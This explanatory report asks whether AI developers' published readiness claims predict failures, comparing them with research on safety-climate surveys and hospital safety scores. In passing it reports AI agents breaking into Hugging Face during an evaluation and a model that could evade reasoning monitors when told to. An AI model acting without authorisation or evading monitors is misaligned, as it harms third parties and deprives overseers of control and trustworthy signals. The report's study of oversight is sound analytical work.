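# Can AI developers' own safety assessments predict their failures?

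## What a readiness self-assessment is and what predicting a failure would mean

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about the dangers of those models and their own preparations for them. Some set rules in advance for how capable a model must become before it needs special protection, and what that protection should be. In others, published with a new model or every few months, the company judges whether the protection it has built is good enough. Such a judgement is a self-assessment, meaning any judgement of an organisation's safety by the organisation or its staff. Construction firms and hospitals assess themselves too, and researchers have spent decades comparing such assessments with accidents.

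A readiness claim is a developer's public statement that its safeguards are adequate for a model or a risk. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a typical one on 1 September 2026, when it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed the safeguards on its newest model "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days later. Customers, insurers and regulators who read such a claim usually cannot inspect the safeguards. They would want to know whether developers that make stronger claims go on to have fewer failures, and whether the claims help at all in predicting which failures will occur.

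Claims about severe harm are hard to check because the term can cover only very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines it as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, they did no severe harm by the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition. A claim that a model will not cause severe harm could therefore remain true after many such incidents. Testing readiness claims requires a wider outcome, such as any serious unauthorised act by a model, even though the developer did not promise exactly that.

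### Surveys, checklists and risk judgements

Organisations assess their own safety in three main ways. One is to survey staff to measure safety climate, which is what employees say about the priority their organisation gives to safety in practice. Schwatka, Hecker and Goldenhar (2016), in *Defining and measuring safety climate*, reviewed 56 articles on the construction industry and found that the questions most often concerned safety policies and training, followed by management's commitment to safety.

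Another way is to go down a list of recommended practices and mark which ones the organisation has adopted. The result is a maturity score, which measures how fully the organisation has adopted those practices. A firm might earn one point for having an incident plan and another for rehearsing it.

The remaining form is the company's own risk judgement. Its experts look at test results, safeguards and ways things could go wrong, then state how much risk is left. In the risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic judged the overall risk from the model to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

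Risk judgements make up most of what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their own readiness. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports cover more than the system cards that accompany each model release. In the February 2026 report, for example, Anthropic assessed its security controls and deployment safeguards as well as its models. The closest thing to a practice checklist is a web page where Anthropic (2026) describes, area by area, how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. In its policy, Anthropic also commits to provide a channel for anonymous reports of noncompliance and to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, but the policy's governance commitments do not include a safety-climate survey of staff. Evidence about surveys and checklists in other industries therefore applies to these developers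 only by analogy.

The analogy is loose, because a risk judgement is an argument rather than a measurement like a survey score. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, analyses the argument in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to the post, Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a model with unintended aims could do catastrophic damage, and argues that the risk through them is low. Much of the case depends on the premise that the models are unlikely to be able to misbehave undetected. That premise allows Anthropic to count not having observed severe misbehaviour as evidence that there is little of it, and several other steps in the argument would also weaken if the premise were wrong. In the same report, as quoted by Axios (2026) in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic also admitted that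 it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one, and describes the ideal as an if-then rule under which a model that reaches a set level of danger must have safeguards of matching strength. OpenAI's framework has a capability threshold called Critical, which a model meets if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In early August 2026, OpenAI's model Astra did so well in tests that the company could not rule out that it had reached this threshold,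 according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). The 2025 rules required OpenAI to halt further development in this case until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, extended its monitoring and trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The company's leadership decides whether to release a model and can accept or reject the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, while a board committee oversees the process. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, with the most advanced cyber uses limited at first to a small group of testers.

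The company that wants to release the model also sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release it. It can also change the rules. On 18 August, after the first warning about Astra and before the release, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The February 2026 rewrite dropped a commitment to reduce the risk of its models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Any comparison of a developer's claims over several years has to account for changes in the standard behind them.

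### From claim to failure

A developer can sincerely claim to be ready and still have a failure, because it may not practise what it claims, its practices may be ineffective, or a failure may happen even if the practices work.

The claim may go beyond the evidence for it. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, an independent evaluator, examined that argument in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion. METR was criticizing the reasoning, so the risk may still have been very low.

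A developer's practice may differ from its claims. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not run on traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. These figures come from Anthropic's own August 2026 report, so a self-assessment did make the gap public, about fifteen months after it began.

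A safeguard may also run exactly as described but work only partly. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still got through this layer. OpenAI also monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised action, but disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade those monitors when testers instructed it to.

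Even then, the state of the safeguards is not enough to predict a failure, which also depends on whether anyone attacks them and whether they are running at all. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said that retrospective tests led it to believe its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. But the agents were running an internal evaluation at the time, so an outsider could have learned nothing about that danger from an accurate claim about the product. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal use and public release as stages with separate protections, and a reader of any readiness claim needs to know which stage it covers.

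Outsiders can test some of these links. An outside assessment is an examination of an organisation's safety by a separate body. An audit is an outside assessment that checks claims or practices against a stated standard, using evidence the auditor has examined. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November 2026 with METR and three other organisations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", but warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. An assessment's scope matters as much as its independence. Anthropic commissions a third-party review roughly once a year, and its policy limits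 that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could catch a missed procedure and still pass an ineffective safeguard because staff followed the procedures for operating it.

### What it would take to predict

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts outcomes measured later. Researchers often express it as a correlation (r), a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together. An r of 0 means they have no linear relation. If higher safety scores go with fewer accidents, r is negative.

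As an invented example, suppose 100 organisations assess themselves in January and ten of them have a serious failure by December.

| Self-assessment in January | Failure by December | No failure | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low score | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| High score | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of all organisations that fail, is 10%. The rate is 25% among low scorers and a little over 6% among high scorers. The score is therefore informative, because a low scorer is four times as likely to fail as a high scorer. The correlation between a high score and failure is -0.25.

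If we treat every low score as an alarm, 15 of the 20 alarms are false alarms, since no failure followed. Five of the ten failures are missed failures, because they struck organisations that had rated themselves highly. Predicting "no failure" for every organisation would be right 90 times out of 100, while following the scores would be right 80 times. The scores would still help an inspector with time for only 20 visits, who would find five of the coming failures by visiting the low scorers and about two by choosing at random. But a customer would be wrong to treat a high score as a guarantee.

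This gets worse when failures are rare. If only ten of 1,000 organisations fail, and the score still flags half of the failures and one in six of the rest, 165 of its 170 alarms are false.

AI developers are also difficult to study because there are few of them and their claims hardly vary. With twelve organisations, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.58 in either direction to pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance, so a relation as strong as the one in the table would most likely be missed. OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk it judges to exceed acceptable levels, so every model it releases belongs in the "high score" row, and there are no releases in the low row to compare them with. Graded judgements allow some comparison. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, so one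 can at least check whether more went wrong after the change.

### When scores and accidents agree for bad reasons

The invented organisations took their scores first and counted failures afterwards, which makes the study prospective. In a retrospective study, researchers compare scores with accidents that happened before the assessment, and the result can mislead. Workers who saw a colleague fall from a scaffold in spring may well give their employer low safety scores in summer. The accident has then caused the low scores, so the correlation does not show whether such scores predict later accidents.

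Timing is a weakness of much of the construction research. In a review of 56 articles, Schwatka and colleagues found ten studies that compared safety climate with injuries in contractors' records. Better scores went with fewer injuries in nine of the ten, but only three of the 56 articles followed people over time.

Agreement can also arise because the same people supply both measures. The studies in the review most often used workers' own reports of their safety behaviour as the outcome. A worker who is content with the job may rate both the company's safety and their own conduct generously on the same form, and the two answers will then match whether or not the site is safe.

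Honest reporting can have the opposite effect on the figures. At 15 companies on the London Olympic Park site, higher safety climate scores were associated with a lower rate of injury accidents but a higher rate of accidents of the kind that employers apparently had to report to the authorities. Schwatka and colleagues suggest that sites with a good safety climate may just be better at reporting accidents, though there were too few serious accidents to be sure.

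AI developers' accident records can miss failures, because the company that claims readiness is often the one that has to notice the failure. In a 2026 letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar wrote that, by the company's own account, an April incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Its record for those months would have looked cleaner without that review.

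### Useful without predicting

Self-assessment can be useful to an organisation even if it does not predict failures. In four of the construction studies, managers rated the safety climate significantly higher than workers on the same site did. Such a gap can show a manager that a safety programme is not running as intended, and the manager can act on it without knowing whether the survey predicts injuries. Similarly, Stelling and colleagues think safety frameworks may be more useful for improving a company internally than for holding it to account from outside.

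Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy, posted on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), found that the company had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic improved its practice by beginning to track the missing techniques systematically. In response to the lateness, it made the rule easier to meet by lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six, on the ground that rushing makes tests worse. An outsider who later saw perfect compliance could not tell whether it came from better practice or an easier rule.

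A self-assessment may predict failures less well because people act on it. If one of the 20 low scorers in the table responds to its result by repairing the fault and then has no failure that year, its low score counts as a false alarm. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 may have prevented an accident with Astra, or there may have been no accident to prevent, and the incident record would be the same in both cases.

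## Safety-climate surveys and later injuries

The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea of safety climate in 1980. Since then, researchers have compared staff surveys with injury records at chemical plants, building sites, hospitals, nuclear power stations and fire departments. Workplaces with better scores tend to have fewer injuries afterwards, but the correlation is weak. Almost all the evidence comes from injuries that happen often enough to count, so it is unclear whether surveys can predict disasters.

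### From answers to a score

In a safety-climate survey, workers rate how strongly they agree with a list of statements, usually on a scale from one to five or one to seven. Some lists are short and general. *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* (Mazzetti, Valente and colleagues, 2020) used six statements with Italian construction workers, including "Workers and management work together to ensure the safest possible conditions". Other lists are written for a single industry. *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018) quotes a statement for lorry drivers: "Company management cares more about on-time delivery than my safety". Agreement with that statement indicates a poor climate, so researchers have to reverse the score before averaging it with the rest.

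In *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014) asked staff at a multinational chemical manufacturer to rate eight statements, such as "My supervisor insists we wear our protective equipment even if it is uncomfortable". They averaged each person's eight ratings, then averaged those scores across each site. Someone who gave four 5s and four 4s would score 4.5. If their only two colleagues at the site scored 4 and 3.5, the site would score 4.

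Averaging answers by site matters because individual answers are noisy. At the chemical company, the site where people worked explained only about 2% of the variation in their answers. With nearly 180 respondents per site, averaging largely cancelled out personal differences and produced fairly stable site scores. The mean across the 42 sites was 4.09 out of 5, and sites typically differed from it by only 0.20 (the standard deviation). Any prediction therefore has to come from small differences between sites that mostly scored well.

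*Identifying and Addressing the Limitations of Safety Climate Surveys* analyzed 110,014 responses from US Naval aircrew over ten years and found substantial non-random bias, which averaging does not remove. Nonresponse can also distort a score. Only 58% of the chemical company's staff answered, and the rest may have had different views. The US Air Force's anonymous surveys are also voluntary (Socias-Morales, Haas and colleagues, 2024).

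How well a survey predicts safety also depends on which statements workers are asked to rate. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) reports a survey of workers at 63 US nuclear power sites on nine topics. (Researchers often use "safety culture" and "safety climate" interchangeably.) The average answer was 5.07 out of 7 on management's commitment to safety and 6.54 on personal responsibility, which included statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Nearly everyone agreed strongly with the statements about personal responsibility, so those answers could hardly distinguish one site from another, and they had little relation to how the plants performed. Workers seem to judge their managers more accurately than themselves, or at least to be more willing to criticize them.

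### Averages across many studies

Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis of safety climate and accidents averaged the results of many studies, giving more weight to the larger ones. Clarke found a stronger relation in the six studies that counted accidents after the survey than in the 25 that counted earlier accidents, which was encouraging for prediction. In *Workplace Safety* (2009), Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues compared climate with other possible influences, including workers' personality, knowledge and motivation, and found that a group's safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries.

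Both analyses combined data that should be separated. Clarke combined studies of individuals' own views with studies of group averages, and Christian and colleagues combined injuries from before and after the survey. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) drew both distinctions in *Safety Climate and Injuries* and left out studies in which the survey and the injuries might have overlapped in time.

Eleven of the studies that Beus and colleagues analyzed, covering 448 groups, measured a group's safety climate before counting its injuries. The average correlation between climate and later injuries was -0.22. Beus and colleagues estimated that it would be -0.24 if the surveys measured climate without error. Outsiders have only the imperfect surveys, so -0.22 is the better guide to how useful they are in practice.

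Beus and colleagues also tested the reverse order and found that earlier injuries predicted a group's climate score slightly better than the score predicted later injuries, at -0.29 after the same correction. They call the difference very small, but it reverses the advantage that Clarke had found for forward-looking studies. Of the 53 results they collected, 42 related a survey to injuries that had already happened, so those results may show mainly that workers notice when colleagues get hurt.

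Jiang and colleagues later pooled a larger set of studies, with 120 samples and 81,213 people, but looked only at individuals' own views of safety climate. The average correlation between these views and accidents and injuries was -0.14. After adjusting for industry risk and questionnaire type, studies that counted injuries after the survey gave correlations about 0.13 closer to zero than those that counted injuries before it, which is a large difference relative to the average.

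| Meta-analysis | Whose view of climate | When the injuries happened | Studies or samples | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Clarke (2006) | Individuals and groups | Before the survey | 25 | -0.22 |
| Clarke (2006) | Individuals and groups | After the survey | 6 | -0.35 |
| Christian and colleagues | Groups | Before or after | 6 | -0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Individuals | Before the survey | 32 | -0.16 |
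| Beus and colleagues | Groups | Before the survey | 10 | -0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups | After the survey | 11 | -0.24 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Individuals | Before or after | 47 | -0.14 |

Safety climate correlates much more strongly with behaviour than with injury. Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between climate and safety behaviour, such as following procedures and wearing protective equipment. The model proposed by Christian and colleagues would explain the difference. In it, climate affects workers' knowledge and motivation, which affect their behaviour, which in turn affects whether anyone gets hurt. The relation weakens at each step, and accidents are rare enough that chance plays a large part in them. Some of the gap may be artificial, though, because workers often report on their own behaviour, as in the study by Mazzetti and colleagues.

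The correlations behind these averages also vary widely between settings. For group climate and later injuries, Beus and colleagues give a 95% credibility interval of -0.65 to 0.18, the range where they would expect the true correlation to fall in nearly all settings. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, then in about one setting in eight a better climate has no relation to later injuries or goes with more of them. In a new industry, the survey may therefore be useless or several times more useful than it is on average.

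Workers' belief that management is committed to safety predicted later injuries more reliably than the other survey topics. Across ten studies, it had a corrected correlation of -0.30 with later injuries, with a narrow credibility interval of -0.41 to -0.18. In the four studies that asked about safety procedures and safety communication, better answers were associated with slightly more injuries later, but 96 groups are too few to support a firm conclusion.

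### What a correlation of -0.22 means for one site

Suppose that climate scores and injury rates both follow bell curves and are jointly normal, the standard model for two related measures. Someone ranks many sites on each measure and divides both rankings at the middle. A site in the worse half on climate then has the following chance of being in the worse half on injuries:

1/2 + arcsin(0.22)/π = 0.50 + 0.07 = 57%

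Of 100 sites with below-average climate scores, 57 would go on to have above-average injury rates, compared with 50 by chance. At the two ends of the credibility interval, the number would be 73 or 44. These figures only illustrate the scale of the relationship, because they assume that injury counts follow a bell curve, and many small sites actually have no injuries in a given year.

The survey is a little better at identifying extremes. Under the same model, a site in the worst tenth on climate has about an 18% chance of being in the worst tenth on injuries, compared with 10% for a random site. That could help an inspector decide which sites to visit first, but more than four in five of the sites it identified would not be in the worst tenth on injuries.

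Weak correlations also take a lot of data to detect. A study would need about 160 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of -0.22 at the usual 5% significance level. Morrow and colleagues describe an earlier study of only 13 offshore oil and gas installations. Its correlations ran in the expected direction but were not statistically significant, which would be expected with so few installations whether or not the surveys worked. There are even fewer leading AI developers, and nobody has published comparable surveys and incident counts for them.

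### How long a survey stays useful

Beus and colleagues found that safety-climate surveys predicted injuries less well when studies counted injuries over a longer period, even though a longer count should be more reliable because one bad month matters less. Differences in the length of that period accounted for 39% of the variation among their 11 results comparing surveys with later injuries. A likely reason is that the workplace changes after the survey, as managers leave, new equipment arrives, or the company acts on the answers. The influence of past injuries on climate scores did not fade in this way, perhaps because workers remember the injuries.

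Bergman and colleagues tested the fading month by month at the chemical company. They linked 7,467 survey responses to more than 14,000 incident records, from two years before the survey to two years after it. Minor incidents included injuries that needed only first aid and damage of less than $10,000. More serious ones included broken bones, back strains that kept people off work for days, and damage of up to $150,000. After accounting for other differences between sites, such as how hazardous their chemical processes were, the researchers calculated how much of the remaining variation in incident rates the survey could explain. The table shows this amount as a share of the total variation.

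| Period counted after the survey | Minor incidents | More serious incidents |
|---|---:|---:|
| First month | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| First 3 months | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| First 6 months | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| First 12 months | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| First 24 months | 5.4% | 0.9% |

One survey predicted minor incidents for two years. It predicted more serious incidents best in the first month, and Bergman and colleagues conclude that it stopped predicting them after three months. They recommend surveying staff at least every quarter to predict serious incidents. Many researchers count incidents over a whole year, which in this case would have led them to conclude that the survey was unrelated to the serious ones.

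The three-month limit is uncertain because it comes from one company and 42 sites, too few for significance tests, so the researchers judged results by their size. Serious incidents are rare in any single month, so a few bad days could account for much of the 10.8%. Not every study shows a steady decline, either. Bergman and colleagues describe a five-year study of work groups by Neal and Griffin, in which climate in the second year correlated with accidents in the fifth year but not in the third or fourth.

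In the same data, a site's rate of minor incidents in the year before the survey had a correlation of 0.90 with its rate in the year after. For more serious incidents, the correlation was 0.71. Before adjusting for differences between sites, the climate score's correlations with the following year's rates were -0.21 for minor incidents and 0.08 for more serious ones. Past incidents therefore predicted later ones far better than the survey did, probably because a site's hazards and reporting habits persist from one year to the next. Bergman and colleagues did not adjust for past incidents, so their study does not show whether the survey would add anything for an outsider who already had last year's records. A survey is more clearly useful where no such records exist or nobody trusts them.

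### Nuclear plants and fire departments

The nuclear study covered almost the whole US industry, with 2,876 usable responses from 97% of operating sites in the summer of 2010. Morrow and colleagues, who worked for the US nuclear regulator and the industry's own safety institute, compared each site's average response with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011.

Sites with better scores had fewer unplanned emergency reactor shutdowns, with a correlation of -0.37 in 2010 and -0.27 in 2011. Some correlations strengthened with time, from -0.11 to -0.31 for power production lost to unplanned events and from -0.27 to -0.45 for an index of chemical impurities in the plant's systems. By the calculation used above, a correlation of -0.45 would give a site in the worse half on the survey a 65% chance of being in the worse half on impurities.

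Those results are better than most injury studies have produced, but picking out the strongest of 11 measures makes the survey look better than it is. The overall score was significantly related to six of the measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, and only three were the same in both years. Several measures count problems inspectors recorded or complaints staff made to the regulator, so they partly reflect how closely inspectors looked and how willing staff were to speak up. The authors call the findings exploratory.

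Workers' injuries were the exception. The rate of accidents that led to lost or restricted work, or to death, had no relation to the overall survey score in 2010. In 2011 the correlation was -0.25, close to the average that Beus and colleagues found elsewhere, but it was not statistically significant. At a nuclear plant, answers to questions about nuclear safety seem to correlate more clearly with how the reactor runs than with workers' injuries.

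A study of US fire departments has larger samples but a weaker design. *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* (Geczik, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used two rounds of surveys, one with 22,719 respondents in 275 departments and the other with 16,882 in 170. Each department received separate scores out of 100 for management's commitment to safety and for supervisors' support. In the first round, each extra point for supervisors' support was associated with 5% lower odds of injury, and each extra point for management's commitment with 2% lower odds. Over ten points, these differences compound to about 40% and 18% lower odds.

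However, firefighters reported injuries from the 12 months before the survey, so these figures do not show that safety-climate scores predict later injuries. The departments had also chosen to take part. The largest effect, 10% lower odds of injury for each point of management commitment, comes from volunteer departments in the second round, where only 34 people reported an injury.

### Injuries that nobody reports

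All of this research depends on recorded injuries. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 US government audit which suggested that workers leave up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a reward. Those reasons may well be most common where the safety climate is poor, so underreporting could bias the results as well as make the data noisier.

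A site with a good safety climate might have 10 injuries, of which workers report 8. A site of the same size with a poor climate might have 20 injuries but also report 8, because its workers fear for their jobs. The survey would correctly identify the more dangerous site, but the records would show the same number of injuries at both. If this pattern is common, the true relation between climate and injury is stronger than -0.22.

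Underreporting could also make the relation between safety climate and injuries look stronger than it is. If a company paid its staff a bonus for every month without a recorded injury, the bonus might both lead them to answer the survey more favorably and discourage them from reporting injuries.

Bergman and colleagues studied a chemical company that encouraged staff, but did not require them, to report "learning events", such as a leaking pipe or a job done without a permit. Sites that reported more of these events went on to have lower climate scores. This suggests that the reports mostly reflected real problems, because if openness were the main influence, sites with a good climate should have reported more. The result is reassuring about this company's voluntary reports, but it does not show how many injuries went unreported, there or elsewhere.

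Asking workers directly about injuries, as the fire-department researchers did, avoids relying on the employer's records. People can still forget or hide an injury, and those who are unhappy with their employer may be more likely to report one. These biases could make the averages in the meta-analyses too low or too high.

### Frequent injuries and rare disasters

Most recorded injuries are cuts, falls and strains. The research is much less informative about explosions and reactor accidents.

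Beus and colleagues compared studies that counted only injuries serious enough to be reportable under US rules with studies that also counted lesser ones. The observed correlation between safety climate and later injuries was -0.08 when only reportable injuries were counted and -0.24 when lesser ones were included. But only two studies, covering 50 groups, counted reportable injuries alone, and the margins of error overlap. Under-reporting is also a known problem in official records. Most reportable injuries are far less serious than disasters, since the category includes any injury that needs medical treatment beyond first aid.

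At the chemical company, the most severe category covered deaths, permanent disability and damage above $150,000. Bergman and colleagues had to exclude it because it had too few cases in four years. Adding more sites would not easily solve this. If the average plant has a disaster once in 1,000 years, one would expect 0.17 disasters at 42 sites over four years, which is 168 years of operation. A researcher would need to study thousands of plants, or follow a few dozen for centuries, to see whether those with poor scores had more disasters.

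Defenders of the surveys reply that small and large failures have common causes. Beus and colleagues point out that a pattern of minor injuries often precedes a severe one. Griffin and Curcuruto note that reviews of major accidents consistently find that features of an organisation's management contributed, and climate surveys cover management. The chemical company's records give the argument some support, since sites with more minor incidents in the year after the survey also tended to have more of the serious ones, with a correlation of 0.56.

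Both kinds of incident there were still fairly ordinary, however. In the nuclear results, the survey score that was associated with emergency shutdowns had no reliable connection with workers' accidents, so a low injury rate would have been a poor sign that a reactor was running smoothly. For rare disasters, researchers may do better to track lesser failures of the dangerous process itself, as Morrow and colleagues did when they counted shutdowns and chemical impurities. This still assumes that the lesser failures lead to the disaster, which such data cannot prove.

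Evidence from individual cases is mixed. Boskeljon-Horst, of the Royal Netherlands Air Force, sees little empirical evidence that safety-culture assessments predict how accident-prone an organisation is, and cites work by Antonsen in which later critical incidents contradicted the assessment. But at BP's Texas City refinery, workers had described their fears in a staff survey before the 2005 explosion. Determining whether such answers predict accidents would also require surveys from refineries where workers were just as afraid but no explosion occurred.

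## Self-reported practices and preparedness scores compared with outcomes

A practice checklist asks an organisation what measures it has in place, such as a hand-washing protocol or a laboratory that can test for a new virus. The answers sound more factual than the workers' opinions collected in a safety-climate survey, but the organisation often gains from a high score. In hospitals, researchers have found almost no relation between these scores and patients' outcomes. For national pandemic preparedness, the results depend on how researchers count deaths. The most encouraging evidence comes from cyber insurance, where a few specific answers seem to predict claims.

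### The Leapfrog hospital survey

The Leapfrog Group is a US non-profit, founded in 2000, whose members are employers and agencies that buy health care. It runs a voluntary survey in which hospitals report, among other things, which practices they have adopted from a list of recommended safe practices. Leapfrog uses these answers to calculate a Safe Practices Score, which is a maturity score in the sense used here.

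Kernisan, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Association Between Hospital-Reported Leapfrog Safe Practices Scores and Inpatient Mortality*, tested whether patients were less likely to die in hospitals with higher self-reported safety scores. Of the 1,075 hospitals that completed the safe-practices part of the 2006 survey, they could identify 155 in a national sample of discharge records, covering about 1.77 million hospital stays. They divided the hospitals into quarters by score and adjusted the death rates for differences between the hospitals' patients.

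| Safe Practices Score | Adjusted share of patients who died | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lowest quarter | 1.97% | 1.78–2.18% |
| Second quarter | 2.04% | 1.84–2.25% |
| Third quarter | 1.96% | 1.77–2.16% |
| Highest quarter | 2.00% | 1.80–2.22% |

The death rate did not fall as the score rose. Each interval extends about a tenth of the rate in either direction, so the study could have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have shown a difference if the score separated safe hospitals from dangerous ones.

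Most people who die in hospital die of something no safety protocol could have prevented, so planned surgery may be a fairer test. *Association Between Leapfrog Safe Practices Score and Hospital Mortality in Major Surgery* (Qian, Lustik and colleagues, 2011) followed about 46,000 patients who had heart bypasses, hip replacements or repairs to the main abdominal artery at hospitals in the 2007 survey. After adjusting for patient and hospital factors, the study found no association between a hospital's total score and its patients' odds of dying (odds ratio 1.000, where 1 means no difference).

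Leapfrog also asks about more concrete measures, such as whether doctors enter prescriptions into a computer system, and the evidence on these is mixed. In data on 1,860 hospitals from the programme's early years, 15.2% of heart-attack patients died within 30 days at hospitals with such a system, against 16.7% at hospitals without one and 17.8% at hospitals that did not report. But these systems are expensive, and a hospital that can afford one may also have more specialists. Qian and colleagues found no association between surgical deaths and either computerised prescribing or specialist staffing of intensive care.

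The safe practices are aimed more directly at preventing infections than deaths. The University of Michigan's *Honesty may not be the best policy for hospital safety grades* describes 2017 research by Shawna Smith and colleagues, who compared the 2013 scores of 1,089 hospitals with two kinds of infection that hospitals had to report, from tubes in large veins and from urinary catheters. They also checked whether Medicare, the federal insurance programme, had penalised the hospitals for readmissions or for harm that patients suffered in their care.

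None of the eight safe-practice measures was associated with the infection figures. Hospitals with better scores on one measure, feedback, had 14% lower odds of a penalty for harm to patients. Eight measures and four outcomes give 32 comparisons, and chance alone would produce one or two results that strong.

The scores also barely differed, with more than half of the hospitals giving themselves full marks on all but one of the measures. The researchers suggested that this could be because hospitals with good scores are more willing to take part, or because those that take part inflate their answers (Ready, 2017, *Self-Reported Quality Measures Don't Add Up, Study Says*). A hospital could also earn full marks truthfully and still be unsafe. Jennifer Meddings, the study's senior author, pointed out that the hand-hygiene measure recorded whether a hospital had hand-washing protocols, not how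 often its staff washed their hands.

### A grade that punished imperfect answers

Leapfrog combines the survey with public data to give each hospital a letter grade from A to F. At the time of the Michigan study, the safe practices made up nearly a quarter of the grade for hospitals that reported them. Leapfrog graded the other hospitals entirely on public data.

It also scored each hospital's safe practices against the average of all the hospitals that reported. Suppose the average is 95 out of 100 and hospitals typically differ from it by 5 points. A hospital with a perfect 100 is then one typical difference above average, the highest possible, and a hospital that admits to 80 is three below. When nearly every hospital claims to be perfect, claiming the same raises a hospital's score only a little, while admitting a gap lowers it a lot.

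In a simulation, Smith and colleagues gave an invented score to each of 1,080 hospitals that had not reported their safe practices. They then recalculated each hospital's grade without changing its infection rates.

| Invented Safe Practices Score | Effect on the 1,080 hospitals |
|---|---|
| Lower than 99% of reporting hospitals | 98% lose at least one letter grade |
| Lower than 90% of reporting hospitals | 54% lose at least one letter grade |
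| Median | 49% gain at least one letter grade |
| Highest | 54% gain at least one letter grade |

A median score helped almost as many hospitals as the highest score did, because the median hospital claimed full marks on nearly everything. A hospital near the bottom would have done better not to report its score. The public would then not see its low score, and the published scores would make hospitals look more alike than they were.

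Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, told Becker's Hospital Review that she was "flabbergasted" by the study (*Leapfrog safety grades penalize hospitals for transparency, study suggests*). Leapfrog replied that a hospital could not work out in advance how to manipulate the grade, because it combined 30 measures and was set on a curve. Binder said that hospitals that supply more data tend to do better over time, because no single bad result then counts for much. Leapfrog also said that it checked every survey response, demanded documents from a random group of hospitals and visited some of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog safety grades may punish honest hospitals* quotes a statement in which Leapfrog said it had "never assumed they correlate 100% with safety outcomes".

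The last point is reasonable, but falling short of 100% is very different from the near-zero correlations the studies found. The argument about complexity is also weak, because a hospital can know that a low score will probably hurt its grade without being able to predict the exact grade. Checking documents guards against invented protocols, but it cannot show whether nurses follow the real ones on a night shift. Leapfrog's better point was that its survey and Medicare's data covered different periods, and that Medicare sometimes combines several buildings that Leapfrog scores separately. These mismatches would make any true relation look weaker.

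Seven years later, in 2024, Leapfrog also began penalising hospitals that skipped the survey. It had previously filled in missing answers with an average or with other public information. According to WUSF's *U.S. judge rules Leapfrog's safety ratings were unfair to nonparticipating hospitals* (2026), it now gave these hospitals the lowest rating on four measures, including computerised prescribing and hand hygiene. The four measures together could account for about a third of the grade. Binder had suggested that the change would be "a major incentive to report to the survey".

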